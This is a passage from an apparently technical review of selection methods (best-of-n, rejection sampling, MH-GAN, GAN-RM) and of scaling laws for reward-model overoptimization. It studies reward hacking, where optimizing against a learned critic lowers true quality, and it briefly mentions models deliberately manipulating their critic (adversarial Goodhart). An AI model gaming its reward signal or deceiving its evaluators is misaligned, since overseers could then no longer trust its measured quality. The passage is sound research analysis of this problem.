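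These are upper limits, and a method can stay far below them. An MH-GAN chain with 640 proposals could in principle make an image hundreds of times as likely, but its target usually doesn't require that. In the four-output example, rejection sampling had a KL divergence of only 0.24 nats, against a limit of 1.35. The number of draws is therefore a better measure of selection pressure in best-of-n than in a sampler with a fixed target.

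DDLS has no such limit, because it moves latents instead of choosing among draws. In the earlier example, where the logit rises by 1 per unit of z, DDLS shifts the mean of z from 0 to 1. The density ratio between the new and old distributions grows without bound as z increases, but the KL divergence is only 0.5 nats. KL divergence is therefore more useful than the density ratio for gradient methods, while for selection among draws it helps to report both.

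Neither measure detects exploitation. In the example, rejection sampling and best-of-4 returned E about equally often, although best-of-4 had more than twice the KL divergence. Most of the extra divergence came from suppressing A and favoring B and C.

KL divergence can also be a poor guide to how many draws are needed. If no output is more than M times as likely under the target as under the base distribution, rejection sampling has a 99% chance of accepting something within 4.6 times M draws. Block and Polyanskiy show that if only the target's KL divergence D is known, coming within ε of the target can require a number of draws that grows roughly like $e^{D/\varepsilon}$, where ε is the largest error in the probability of any set of outputs. This is because a target with a modest KL divergence may still put a few percent of its probability on outputs that the base distribution almost never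 produces. They also prove that a modified version of von Neumann's 1951 rejection sampler is close to the best possible method for this problem.

### A discriminator as the reward model for best-of-n

The critic and the selection rule can be chosen separately, and one recent method combines a discriminator with best-of-n. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAN-RM, a way to get a reward model for image generators without the expense of collecting preferences. It needs a few hundred examples of the kind of image the user wants, and no comparisons or ratings. ImageReward, by contrast, learned from 137,000 expert comparisons, and PickScore from about a million crowdsourced preferences.

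The main experiment used 500 images from JourneyDB, a collection of pictures made with the image generator Midjourney, and an equal number of outputs from the model to be improved. The critic passes each image through the vision part of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. A small network on top outputs the probability that the image belongs to the target set. Training adjusts only this small network, using the usual loss for a two-way classifier.

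A further step in the paper, rank-based bootstrapping, enlarges the training set. The critic scores a new batch of generated images. The highest-scoring ones join the target side with a label of $e^{-\alpha k}$, where k is the image's rank and α sets how fast the label falls, and some lower-scoring ones join the other side with a label of 0. The critic then trains again on everything. This improved most of the measures slightly, but the critic's output no longer estimates a density ratio between target images and generated ones, since some generated images now count partly as targets. Accept–reject sampling would therefore need a fresh calibration, but best-of-n would not, because it needs only the ranking.

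The table shows the results of best-of-10 selection for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The comparison method, Diffusion-DPO, fine-tunes the generator on about a million human preferences instead of selecting among samples.

| Generator and method | FID | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 alone | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.46 |
| SD 1.5, best-of-10 with GAN-RM | 68.51 | 0.072 | 19.65 |
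| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.87 |
| SDXL alone | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.24 |
| SDXL, best-of-10 with GAN-RM | 62.05 | 0.890 | 21.31 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.63 |

On SD 1.5, selection with 500 unrated images came close to Diffusion-DPO in FID but achieved only about half of Diffusion-DPO's gain in ImageReward and PickScore. FID is the measure most favorable to GAN-RM because it was computed against JourneyDB, the source of the critic's target images. The gains on the two reward models are better evidence that people would like the results, since neither model was used for selection. A study with 14 volunteers found a 74.4% preference for GAN-RM's images over SD 1.5's, but the GAN-RM images came from a generator fine-tuned with the critic, so the study doesn't test best-of-n.

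Fifty target images worked almost as well as 500, with best-of-10 reaching an FID of 68.94 and 68.50 respectively. Perhaps the critic mostly learned the overall look of Midjourney's pictures, which takes only a few examples. The critic also isn't given the prompt, so it can't assess whether an image shows what the user asked for. This did no visible harm in the quality experiment, where a measure of how well images matched their prompts rose slightly for both generators.

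In a separate experiment selecting for safe images, best-of-10 lowered a measure of inappropriate content from 42 to 34 for SD 1.5. The match with the prompt also fell, from 0.698 to 0.659, which may be partly because some prompts asked for unsafe content.

FID fell from 70.09 with two candidates to 69.96 with six and 68.51 with ten. The paper leaves larger numbers to future work. Ten candidates allow a density ratio of at most 10 and a KL divergence of at most 1.40 nats, so these results are little evidence about strong selection. In the four-output example, best-of-10 with a perfect discriminator would return C 61% of the time, though C makes up only 25% of the data. With more candidates, GAN-RM might likewise return the images least like the generator's usual output instead of a representative sample of the target images.

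Fine-tuning allows GAN-RM's critic to be retrained as the generator improves, an option that best-of-n lacks. After each round of training, Liu and colleagues retrained the critic to distinguish the target images from the improved generator's outputs. Over three rounds, FID for SD 1.5 fell from 72.06 to 66.20, then 64.98 and 63.61. Retraining can correct the critic's scores for the images that the previous round of selection favored, much as GAN training does for a discriminator.

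## Did selection exploit the errors of GAN discriminators?

If selection exploits a discriminator's errors, images that score well but look wrong should become more common as selection gets stricter. Researchers developed the GAN methods to improve images, not to find when selection does harm, but their experiments still give some evidence. Several researchers found a loss of variety. None found a clear fall in the quality of individual images, though they had few ways to detect one.

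### Inception Scores under stricter selection

Azadi and colleagues varied the shift γ so that DRS kept between 14% and 100% of the ImageNet images. As the acceptance rate fell, the Inception Score rose and then leveled off. They did not plot this curve for FID.

Azadi and colleagues' discriminator seemed to make errors. It gave high acceptance probabilities to a small group of images that the Inception classifier couldn't clearly assign to any class. They suggest that this happened because the discriminator was not ideal. The evidence is indirect, since a classifier can also fail to recognize a good image.

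In another test, they chose a convincing and an unconvincing image of the same class and generated nine more from latent vectors spaced evenly between the two. The acceptance probability usually fell along the path from the convincing image to the unconvincing one. The discriminator's scores therefore broadly agreed with human judgment, at least for the few pairs they show.

The MH-GAN's Inception Score also leveled off after about 400 proposals, and Turner and colleagues report no decline at 640. But this is weak evidence against exploitation, because a Markov chain with a fixed target distribution should level off even if the discriminator is wrong.

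Turner and colleagues also noticed that on CIFAR-10 the calibrated MH-GAN favored animal-like images with four legs. Perhaps the generator had made too few of these, or the discriminator overrated them. The Inception Score can't distinguish between these explanations.

On the 25-cluster grid, Verine and colleagues gave several methods more computing time. The share of good points leveled off for DRS, the MH-GAN and the optimal budgeted rule, which reached about 93%. They don't report a decline for any of the three.

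### What a hard threshold does

The clearest case of damage comes from the same grid, where Azadi and colleagues' hard threshold lost five of the 25 clusters with a fully trained discriminator and 21 with a less trained one. With the less trained discriminator, 99.8% of the points the threshold kept were good, about the same as in the real data. At the same acceptance rate, DRS kept nearly all the clusters. The standard deviation of its good points was 0.10, compared with 0.11 before selection and 0.05 in the real data, so it didn't just select points near the cluster centers.

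A threshold can remove clusters even when the density ratios are exact. But the acceptance rate was the same with both discriminators, so the difference between losing 21 clusters and losing five must come from the discriminator. The less trained discriminator apparently overrated four clusters that were no better than the others, and the threshold kept only those. Selection therefore exploited the discriminator's errors, although each selected point looked fine on its own.

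The result is relevant to best-of-n, which also favors top-ranked samples. If a threshold keeps the top sixteenth of the generator's output, best-of-16 returns a sample from that sixteenth 64% of the time.

Best-of-n can be even more selective than a threshold, because it increasingly favors the highest scores as n grows, while a threshold treats all samples above it equally. If the four surviving clusters contained 16% of the generator's points and those points outranked all the others, best-of-20 would return one of them 97% of the time.

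### Precision and recall under selection

Precision and recall measure quality and variety separately. In the version Issenhuth and colleagues use, a network trained on ImageNet converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. Each real image has a neighborhood that extends to its third-nearest real neighbor. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these neighborhoods. Recall reverses the roles and is the share of real images that fall inside the neighborhood of at least one generated image.

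They compared several ways of selecting or improving images of faces (CelebA) and churches. One was sampling-importance-resampling (SIR), which draws n images and picks one with probability proportional to its density ratio. This is soft best-of-n with λ = 1 and the discriminator's logit as the reward. The others were DOT, which follows the discriminator's gradient, and their own latent reweighting combined with gradient ascent on the learned weights. EMD in the table is the earth mover's distance to the real images, so lower is better.

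| Method | Faces: precision | recall | EMD | Churches: precision | recall | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 74.2% | 60.7% | 25.4 | 55.6% | 62.4% | 23.6 |
| SIR, n = 10 | 79.5% | 57.3% | 24.9 | 60.5% | 58.1% | 23.4 |
| SIR, n = 50 | 80.2% | 57.4% | 25.0 | 61.2% | 57.8% | 23.4 |
| DOT, 10 steps | 81.3% | 52.9% | 25.0 | 67.4% | 48.3% | 23.1 |
| DOT, 50 steps | 82.3% | 52.1% | 25.0 | 68.8% | 37.0% | 23.6 |
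| Reweighting and ascent, 10 steps | 83.3% | 52.7% | 24.5 | 72.6% | 43.2% | 22.6 |
| Reweighting and ascent, 50 steps | 89.2% | 36.1% | 25.0 | 78.6% | 34.1% | 22.6 |

Every method raised precision and lowered recall. SIR changed little between 10 and 50 draws, as expected, because its target is fixed. The gradient methods continued to gain precision and lose variety. For churches, 10 steps of DOT brought the output closer to the real images, but 50 steps undid the whole gain. For faces, reweighting with ascent also lost more than half of its gain.

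These reversals look like overoptimization, because optimizing more against a learned score eventually worsened the overall match with the data. But precision was still rising, so the match worsened through a loss of variety.

SIR also made FID worse, from 11.30 to 12.01 for faces and from 6.91 to 7.36 for churches, although EMD improved slightly. On a simpler dataset of points along a spiral in a plane, both DRS and SIR moved the output further from the data, raising EMD from 0.030 to 0.036 with DRS and to 0.037 with SIR. Issenhuth and colleagues blame the use of density ratios, but they didn't calibrate the discriminator, which may have contributed.

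Other experiments found no such loss. In *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) write that rejection sampling improves quality at the expense of diversity, but their results for DRS on CelebA don't show this. For one GAN, precision stayed at 0.68 and recall at 0.44, while FID improved from 7.12 to 7.04. Results for a second GAN were almost the same. DRS may have changed the output very little. In Verine and colleagues' test on a diffusion model, keeping only a quarter of the images left recall at about 87%.

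Verine and colleagues also prove that rejection doesn't have to reduce variety. They define precision and recall by how much two distributions overlap, which allows a range of trade-offs between precision and recall. With exact density ratios and a budget of K draws per accepted image, their optimal rule multiplies the precision available at each recall level by K, up to 100%. For example, K = 2 raises precision from 40% to 80% at the same recall.

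The losses that Issenhuth and colleagues found must therefore come from inexact density ratios, the selection rules or the way they measured recall. Their recall measure can exaggerate a loss. A stray generated image has distant neighbors and so a large neighborhood, which may contain real images that it doesn't resemble. Rejecting it can lower recall without removing any real variety. This could explain a drop of a few points, but probably not the fall from 62% to 37%, when the earlier gain in EMD also disappeared.

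### Two tests without Inception

Mo, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Mining GOLD Samples for Conditional GANs*, judged generated images by their usefulness. They trained a classifier on the images and measured its accuracy on real ones, which depends on both quality and variety. Their selection rule was a version of DRS for GANs that generate images of a requested class. It adds a term to the logit for how clearly an image belongs to that class. They set γ at different percentiles of the scores, with a higher percentile rejecting more images. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

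| Percentile for γ | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| No selection | 35.15% ± 0.51 |
| 10th | 35.80% ± 0.42 |
| 30th | 35.87% ± 0.61 |
| 50th | 35.98% ± 1.15 |
| 70th | 35.85% ± 0.53 |
| 90th | 35.33% ± 0.53 |

Accuracy rises and then falls, and Mo and colleagues attribute the fall to lost diversity. This is the accept–reject result closest to the pattern of overoptimization, but the fall from the peak is only 0.65 percentage points, which is within the margins of error.

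Selection with a discriminator did even less for text. In an appendix to *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), the researchers trained a discriminator on a fixed generator's text and rejected samples that scored below a threshold. They expected a higher threshold to improve quality and reduce diversity, but neither changed much, even with the best discriminator from 100 trials. They advised against the method.

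### Why did no one report worse images?

One possible reason is that selection was too weak. DRS kept at least 14% of the ImageNet images, which limits the KL divergence to about 2 nats, compared with 10 nats for best-of-60,000. The MH-GAN and SIR used more draws, but their fixed targets limited the effect of the extra draws. Stronger selection might have produced worse images.

But a KL divergence of 2 nats is enough to lose most of a generator's clusters. If a generator produces 25 clusters equally often, and selection keeps every sample from four of them and none from the rest, the divergence is ln(25/4), or 1.83 nats. The hard threshold lost clusters in roughly this way at the same acceptance rate as DRS, which kept nearly all of them. Low pressure therefore can't be the only reason that DRS did well. The selection rule and the accuracy of the discriminator also mattered.

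Another possible reason is that each discriminator had trained on samples from the generator it filtered. When a generator produces many images that the discriminator overrates, further training lowers those images' scores. Turner and colleagues note that their discriminator only has to be accurate on generated samples and real data, because selection never applies it to anything else. Gradient methods lose this protection when they move samples outside that range, as Liu and colleagues warned when they proposed collaborative sampling.

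The threshold experiment supports this explanation, since extra training against the fixed generator reduced the number of lost clusters from 21 to 5. But Issenhuth and colleagues found that performance dropped quickly when they trained the discriminator further without regularization. Discriminators also vary during ordinary training. Lee and colleagues found a single estimate of the density ratio too unstable for their purposes, so they used averages over many training steps.

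Critics that had not trained on the generator's samples have caused problems in newer work. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, applied best-of-n to a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They kept the images that a general-purpose image network, CLIP or DINO, matched best to the requested class. The Inception Score rose, but variety fell and eventually collapsed as they used more computation. They call this verifier hacking. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) calls the same problem prevalent, citing an aesthetic critic that ignores details of the prompt. Its experiments used best-of-195, which allows up to 4.3 nats.

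These studies don't isolate the effect of the critic's training data, because the generator, the selection rule and the amount of selection also differed from those in the GAN experiments. A direct test would keep all three fixed and compare a discriminator trained on the generator's own samples with one trained on samples from a different generator. None of the GAN papers discussed here reports such a test.

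There is stronger evidence for the remaining explanation, that the measures could miss a decline. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the Inception Score improved while variety collapsed. A generator that makes only one perfect image per class can get the maximum score. FID can also improve while individual images get worse. When Verine and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN on CelebA to work with later rejection of samples, the large improvement in FID came from variety. Recall rose from 58% to 65%, while precision fell from 80% to 74%.

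Even precision and recall can miss changes in rare features. Lee and colleagues found that about 4.2% of the CelebA photographs show a mustache, compared with 0.16% of one GAN's images. A rule that keeps 14% of the GAN's images can raise the share with mustaches at most 7.1-fold, to about 1.1%. A discriminator that underrates mustaches could remove most of them while barely changing overall recall.

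For real images, all these measures also depend on other trained networks, which may share some of the discriminator's errors. Human judgments would be a better check, but very few exist. Turner and colleagues' five labelers found five cases out of 16 in which only the unselected face was distorted, and none in which only the MH-GAN's face was. This suggests that selection with 800 proposals per chain improved individual images. But this is only one setting, so it doesn't show whether stronger selection would eventually reduce quality.

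Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments avoid this difficulty by treating a larger model's score as the true reward. GAN researchers could do something similar with toy data, where the correct distribution is known. They could run best-of-n on the 25-cluster grid, increase n into the thousands, and count the good points and the clusters that still contain samples. The GAN papers discussed here don't report that experiment.

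## How does true quality change as best-of-n selection grows stronger?

Gao and colleagues raised n to 60,000 with reward models and measured the gold reward along the way, a kind of experiment that the GAN papers lack. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward first rose and then fell as n grew, while the critic's own score kept rising.

### A larger model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on examples written by people. In each pair, they marked the response that the 6-billion-parameter gold model scored higher. They kept 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train critics with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

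One large pool of scored responses is enough to measure every smaller n. Rank K responses to a prompt by the critic's score, starting with the lowest. If someone picks n of them at random, the response in position j wins when the other n − 1 picks all come from the j − 1 responses below it. The probability of this is

$$\binom{j-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{n}$$

Weighting each response's gold reward by this probability gives the average result of best-of-n, with much less random error than repeated trials.

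Results on individual prompts are noisy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter critic returned "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a higher critic score but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and here it scored the pothole definition above the correct answer.

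### The fitted law

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and R the average gold reward, with the base distribution's average set to 0. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the results fit

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants for a given critic. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to 0 at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak. Since KL divergence is d², the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence.

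Suppose the peak is at 2 nats, or n of about 19. Best-of-4 then achieves 81% of the maximum gain. The gain falls to zero at 8 nats, or n of about 8,100, and beyond that a single unselected response is better on average. The curve is flat near its peak, so a moderate error in choosing n reduces quality only slightly.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the outcome well. That successful prediction is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the critic's own score, although it looked roughly proportional to d.

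### What changes the curve

True quality peaked higher with larger critics. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the critic's number of parameters, and β fell as critics grew. This makes it possible to predict the peak for a critic of an untested size.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the constants followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, critics of every size did little better than random guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. The average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

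A larger language model gained less from selection, because its unselected responses were already better. Gao and colleagues expected a 6-billion-parameter model to overoptimize sooner than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the critic's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same for both models. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so this result is less certain than the one for critic size.

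### Why KL divergence can't compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well with the same critics. The fitted law for this method was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

with different constants. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, and also to go past it. Someone who compared the two methods at equal KL divergence might conclude that reinforcement learning is safer, when it had simply done less optimization.

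The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, because every response still comes from the original model. In reinforcement learning, each step changes a model that earlier steps have already changed, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that change may be unrelated to the reward. For example, a model could adopt a different but equally good style, which would increase the KL divergence without changing either reward.

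Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the critic's score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher critic score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. The critic's score is therefore a better scale than KL divergence for comparing the two methods, at least when they use the same critic.

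The rise and fall also appears in training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and a similar method, SLiC, to train models to summarize Reddit posts. For all three methods, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The law for reinforcement learning fit well, but a quadratic in d, the form that Gao's group had used for best-of-n, fit about equally well, so these results don't show which formula is better.

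### Why noise alone doesn't cause a decline

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of four ways this can happen.

In regressional Goodhart, the critic's score is the true reward plus random noise, and selection favors responses with lucky noise. Let X be the true reward and Z an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0. The expected true reward of a response with score c is

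$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true reward and the noise in the score have equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the score. With standard deviations of 1, best-of-16 raises the score by 2.50 and the true reward by 1.25. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.58 and 2.29. A perfect critic would have raised the true reward by 1.77 and 3.24, so the noise reduces the gain, but the average true reward never falls as n grows.

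A decline therefore requires a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favors responses so unusual that the critic's training no longer applies. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a critic may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. On this interpretation, α reflects how much noise slows the gain, and β reflects how badly the critic judges unusual responses. This would explain why β falls as critics get larger, but the experiment didn't test the explanation separately.

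Causal Goodhart occurs when the critic rewards a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but adding words doesn't make an answer informative. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like noise. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the model producing the responses deliberately manipulates the critic. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their laws might not hold for models that can.

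### Can quality turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction once. If this holds, the best n is easy to find, because once quality starts to fall, increasing n further never restores it.

The theorem depends on how quality varies with the critic's ranking. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at score quantile u. Since the winner's quantile has density $n u^{n-1}$, the average true reward of best-of-n is

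$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

and one more draw changes it by

$$V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, Q'(u)\, du$$

The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the first n draws all fall below quantile u and the next one lands above it. An extra draw matters only if it beats the current winner, and its effect is then the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of the hundredth draw depends mostly on how Q changes near the 99th percentile.

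Suppose Q rises up to some quantile $u_*$ and falls after it. Dividing the last integral by $u_*^n$ doesn't change its sign, and it turns $u^n$ into $(u/u_*)^n$. As n grows, this factor shrinks below $u_*$, where Q rises, and increases above $u_*$, where Q falls. The gains therefore shrink relative to the losses, so the total can change from positive to negative only once.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose responses in the lower half of the ranking are worth 0, those from the median to the 99th percentile are worth 1, those between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles are worth 0, and the top 0.01% are worth 1. The average true reward climbs to 0.93 at n = 6, drops to 0.05 around n = 460, and rises again to 0.99 at n = 50,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a correct version in *Whether or Where?*, showing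 that the average true reward under best-of-n can't have more turning points than Q. A single peak is guaranteed only if Q has at most one.

When Q does have at most one turning point, its slope at the two ends of the ranking gives the four cases that Khalaf and colleagues describe:

| Q at the bottom of the ranking | Q at the top | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Keeps improving |
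| Rising | Falling | Improves, then declines ("reward hacking") |
| Falling | Rising | Declines, then improves ("reward grokking") |
| Falling | Falling | Declines from the start |

In the second case, the turning point can fall below n = 1, because n is continuous in the mathematics. When it does, even drawing a second sample lowers true quality. This happens, for example, if Q rises only over the lowest tenth of the ranking and falls steadily after that.

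A test with a small n reveals almost nothing about the top of the ranking. If two critics differ only in how they order the top 0.01% of responses, their results for best-of-100 can differ by at most 1% of the range of the true reward. For best-of-10,000, the difference can reach 63%. So a curve that is still rising at the largest n tested may fall at larger n. Khalaf and colleagues demonstrated this with 60,000 responses to one prompt. They used an artificial critic that was exactly right except near the top of its ranking, where they reversed the relationship between score and quality, and the true reward rose and then fell as n grew.

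### Which errors make the curve turn down

Gui, Shao and colleagues worked out what happens to a bounded true reward as selection grows stronger, when the critic's score is the true reward plus an independent error. An extremely high score can come from a very good response or a very large error, so the result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

When the reward model's errors are normally distributed, each further unit of error is much less likely than the last, so a higher score is increasingly likely to come from a good response rather than a large error. The true reward of best-of-n therefore approaches the highest possible value as n grows.

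If the reward model's errors follow a Laplace distribution, their probability falls by a constant factor with each additional point of error, so even an extremely high score is only limited evidence that a response is correct. Suppose a quarter of responses are correct, a correct response gets an extra point, and the probability of an error falls by a factor of e per point. A very high score then multiplies the odds of correctness by e, from 1:3 to about 0.9:1, so accuracy levels off at about 48% as n grows.

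When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, as in a Student t distribution, a huge error is almost as likely as one that is slightly larger. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of high quality, and as n grows, the average true reward of the selected sample eventually returns to that of the base distribution. If a moderate n raised the true reward above that average, increasing n further must eventually lower it.

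They simulated these cases with n up to 512. For t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward rose and then fell at every tested correlation between score and true reward. A stronger correlation delayed and weakened the decline but didn't prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution looks almost normal except far out in the tails, the true reward was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually fall.

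None of these errors can bring the true reward below the base average in the limit, but the law fitted by Gao and colleagues eventually falls below it. For the true reward to end up below that average, the errors must depend on the response. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that normally distributed errors are enough if they vary most for bad responses, because the highest scores then go mostly to bad responses with large positive errors. In one such simulation, best-of-n did worse than random selection.

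### When wrong answers have more variable scores

The same mechanism can operate when each answer is either right or wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct responses are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of incorrect responses with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$.

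Going from one draw to two raises accuracy if a correct response outscores an incorrect one more than half the time, which means $\mu_c > \mu_w$. For large n, the group with the larger standard deviation wins, since its highest score grows faster. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls toward zero if correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. The highest scores of the two groups are about equal when

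$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2 \ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

which gives

$$\ln n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If correct responses score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.4 respectively, n* is about 23. Lowering the incorrect responses' standard deviation to 1.2 raises n* to about 270,000, so a small change in the spread of scores can determine whether anyone sees the decline. The formula only approximates the best n. For example, it ignores the share of correct responses, though including that share made very little difference in the early-stopping tests.

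Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,878 pairings of a math, formal proof or programming problem with a language model, using 10,000 responses for each pairing. They scored the responses with six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard comparison of reward models. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. As n grew, accuracy fell in some settings, and best-of-n often fell further behind a perfect selector, which finds a correct response whenever there is one.

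### Tests with checkable answers

Problems with known answers avoid the gold model's main weakness because correctness can be checked without another network. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from three collections, and a reward model called OASST chose among up to 512 answers to each. Best-of-512 has a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats.

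| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer reward models, which had 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues chose OASST because it did better than both on that benchmark.

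Gui, Shao and colleagues found no statistically clear decline up to n = 256 with other combinations of models and tasks. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, and tested four reward models that saw both question and answer. At least two of these reward models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, were much larger than the small ones that failed for Yu's group. This fits Gao's finding about critic size, but the language models also differed.

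With one reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 did decline when the model was given only the answer. It peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The decline nearly disappeared when Gui, Shao and colleagues hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the unfamiliar input format may have caused much of it.

They also examined public data with 32 responses per prompt, pairing 13 reward models with five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving the programming problems in MBPP+, responses ranked in the top eighth were correct less often than the average response. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points. With three others, including Nemotron-340B, it fell from the second draw onward, by up to 17.1 points at n = 32, so even a very large critic can fail. The other 59 combinations might still fail at a larger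 n, because best-of-32 allows only 2.5 nats of KL divergence from the original sampling distribution.

A critic's average accuracy at ranking correct responses above incorrect ones predicted where limiting n would help. It was almost as good a predictor as a measure confined to the top of the ranking. In the simulations, some critics ranked well on average but failed at the top. The public data contained too few failures to distinguish the two measures.

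### How much selection the preference data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule for the effect of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their critics had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated the responses. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, with 300 comparisons for each training prompt. They tested each critic on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the highest average gold reward across the values of n they tried.

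For the smallest critic, this peak gain closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

with an R² of 0.992, meaning that the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation among ten trained critics. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fit much worse, with R² values of 0.571 and 0.803. But a formula with ln M in place of its square root reached 0.990, and the difference was not statistically significant. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves have almost the same shape. For the larger critics, the square root fit significantly better, although its R² was slightly lower, at 0.989 and 0.972.

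The pattern also held when exponential tilting replaced best-of-n. It held again when a third of the preference labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking, though the fits were looser. With these noisy labels, ln M fit the smallest critic's results slightly better than √(ln M) did.

The square root comes from a simple model of the problem. Imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A selection rule may use M comparisons and move the output by at most K nats from a base distribution that ignores reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain can't exceed

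$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\left(K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\right)}$$

Two limits apply to the gain in true quality. With normally distributed rewards, even a perfect critic can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from K nats, which explains why the curve found by Gao's group initially rises at most in proportion to d. The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so choosing one of them gives only average quality. At best, selection finds the top response among those 2pM, and the highest of m normal values is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, where here $m = 2pM$.

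The proof includes a method whose gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of this bound when both K and the amount of data are large. The method takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair once, which gives their full order if the labels have no noise.

The two limits are equal when K is about ln(2pM). Below that point, stronger selection can still use more of the information in the data, but beyond it there is none left to use. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, n should grow in proportion to M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many draws. Increasing both tenfold raises the bound only slightly, by 15% if 2pM goes from 1,000 to 10,000.

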